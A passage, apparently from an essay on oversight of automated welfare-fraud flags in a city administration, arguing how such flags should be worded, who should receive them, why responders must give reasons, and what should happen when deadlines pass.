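The flag's question has to leave both answers open. "Why is the city discriminating against group A?" presupposes discrimination, while a manager could too easily answer yes to "Does work status explain the gap?" and move on. The choice of evidence can also bias her answer. If the flag gave only the lower figure of 0.08, she might think the problem was minor without noticing that she had accepted work status as an excuse.

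The named person must be able to change what the flag is about. A caseworker can cancel one home visit, but she can't stop the city from selecting self-employed people more often, so a flag about that pattern should go to a manager or the council. A committee's shared inbox is a poor substitute for a named person, because each member can assume that someone else has replied.

She should have to give a reason whether she accepts or rejects the flag. Otherwise, accepting it becomes the easy choice, as it seems to be for Chinese judges. Staff who accept nearly every flag also create a legal problem, since the SCHUFA ruling suggests that a court could treat the flag as the decision. The reason also has to answer the question. "Self-employed income is harder to check" explains why the city looks at these applicants more closely, but not why it visits their homes before asking for their invoices.

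The city must also decide what happens if nobody answers by the deadline. A home visit can wait until someone does, but there is a good reason to let a payment go ahead: an official's delay would hurt an applicant who needs the money for rent. The council should set these defaults itself, because in an understaffed office they may determine the outcome of many cases.
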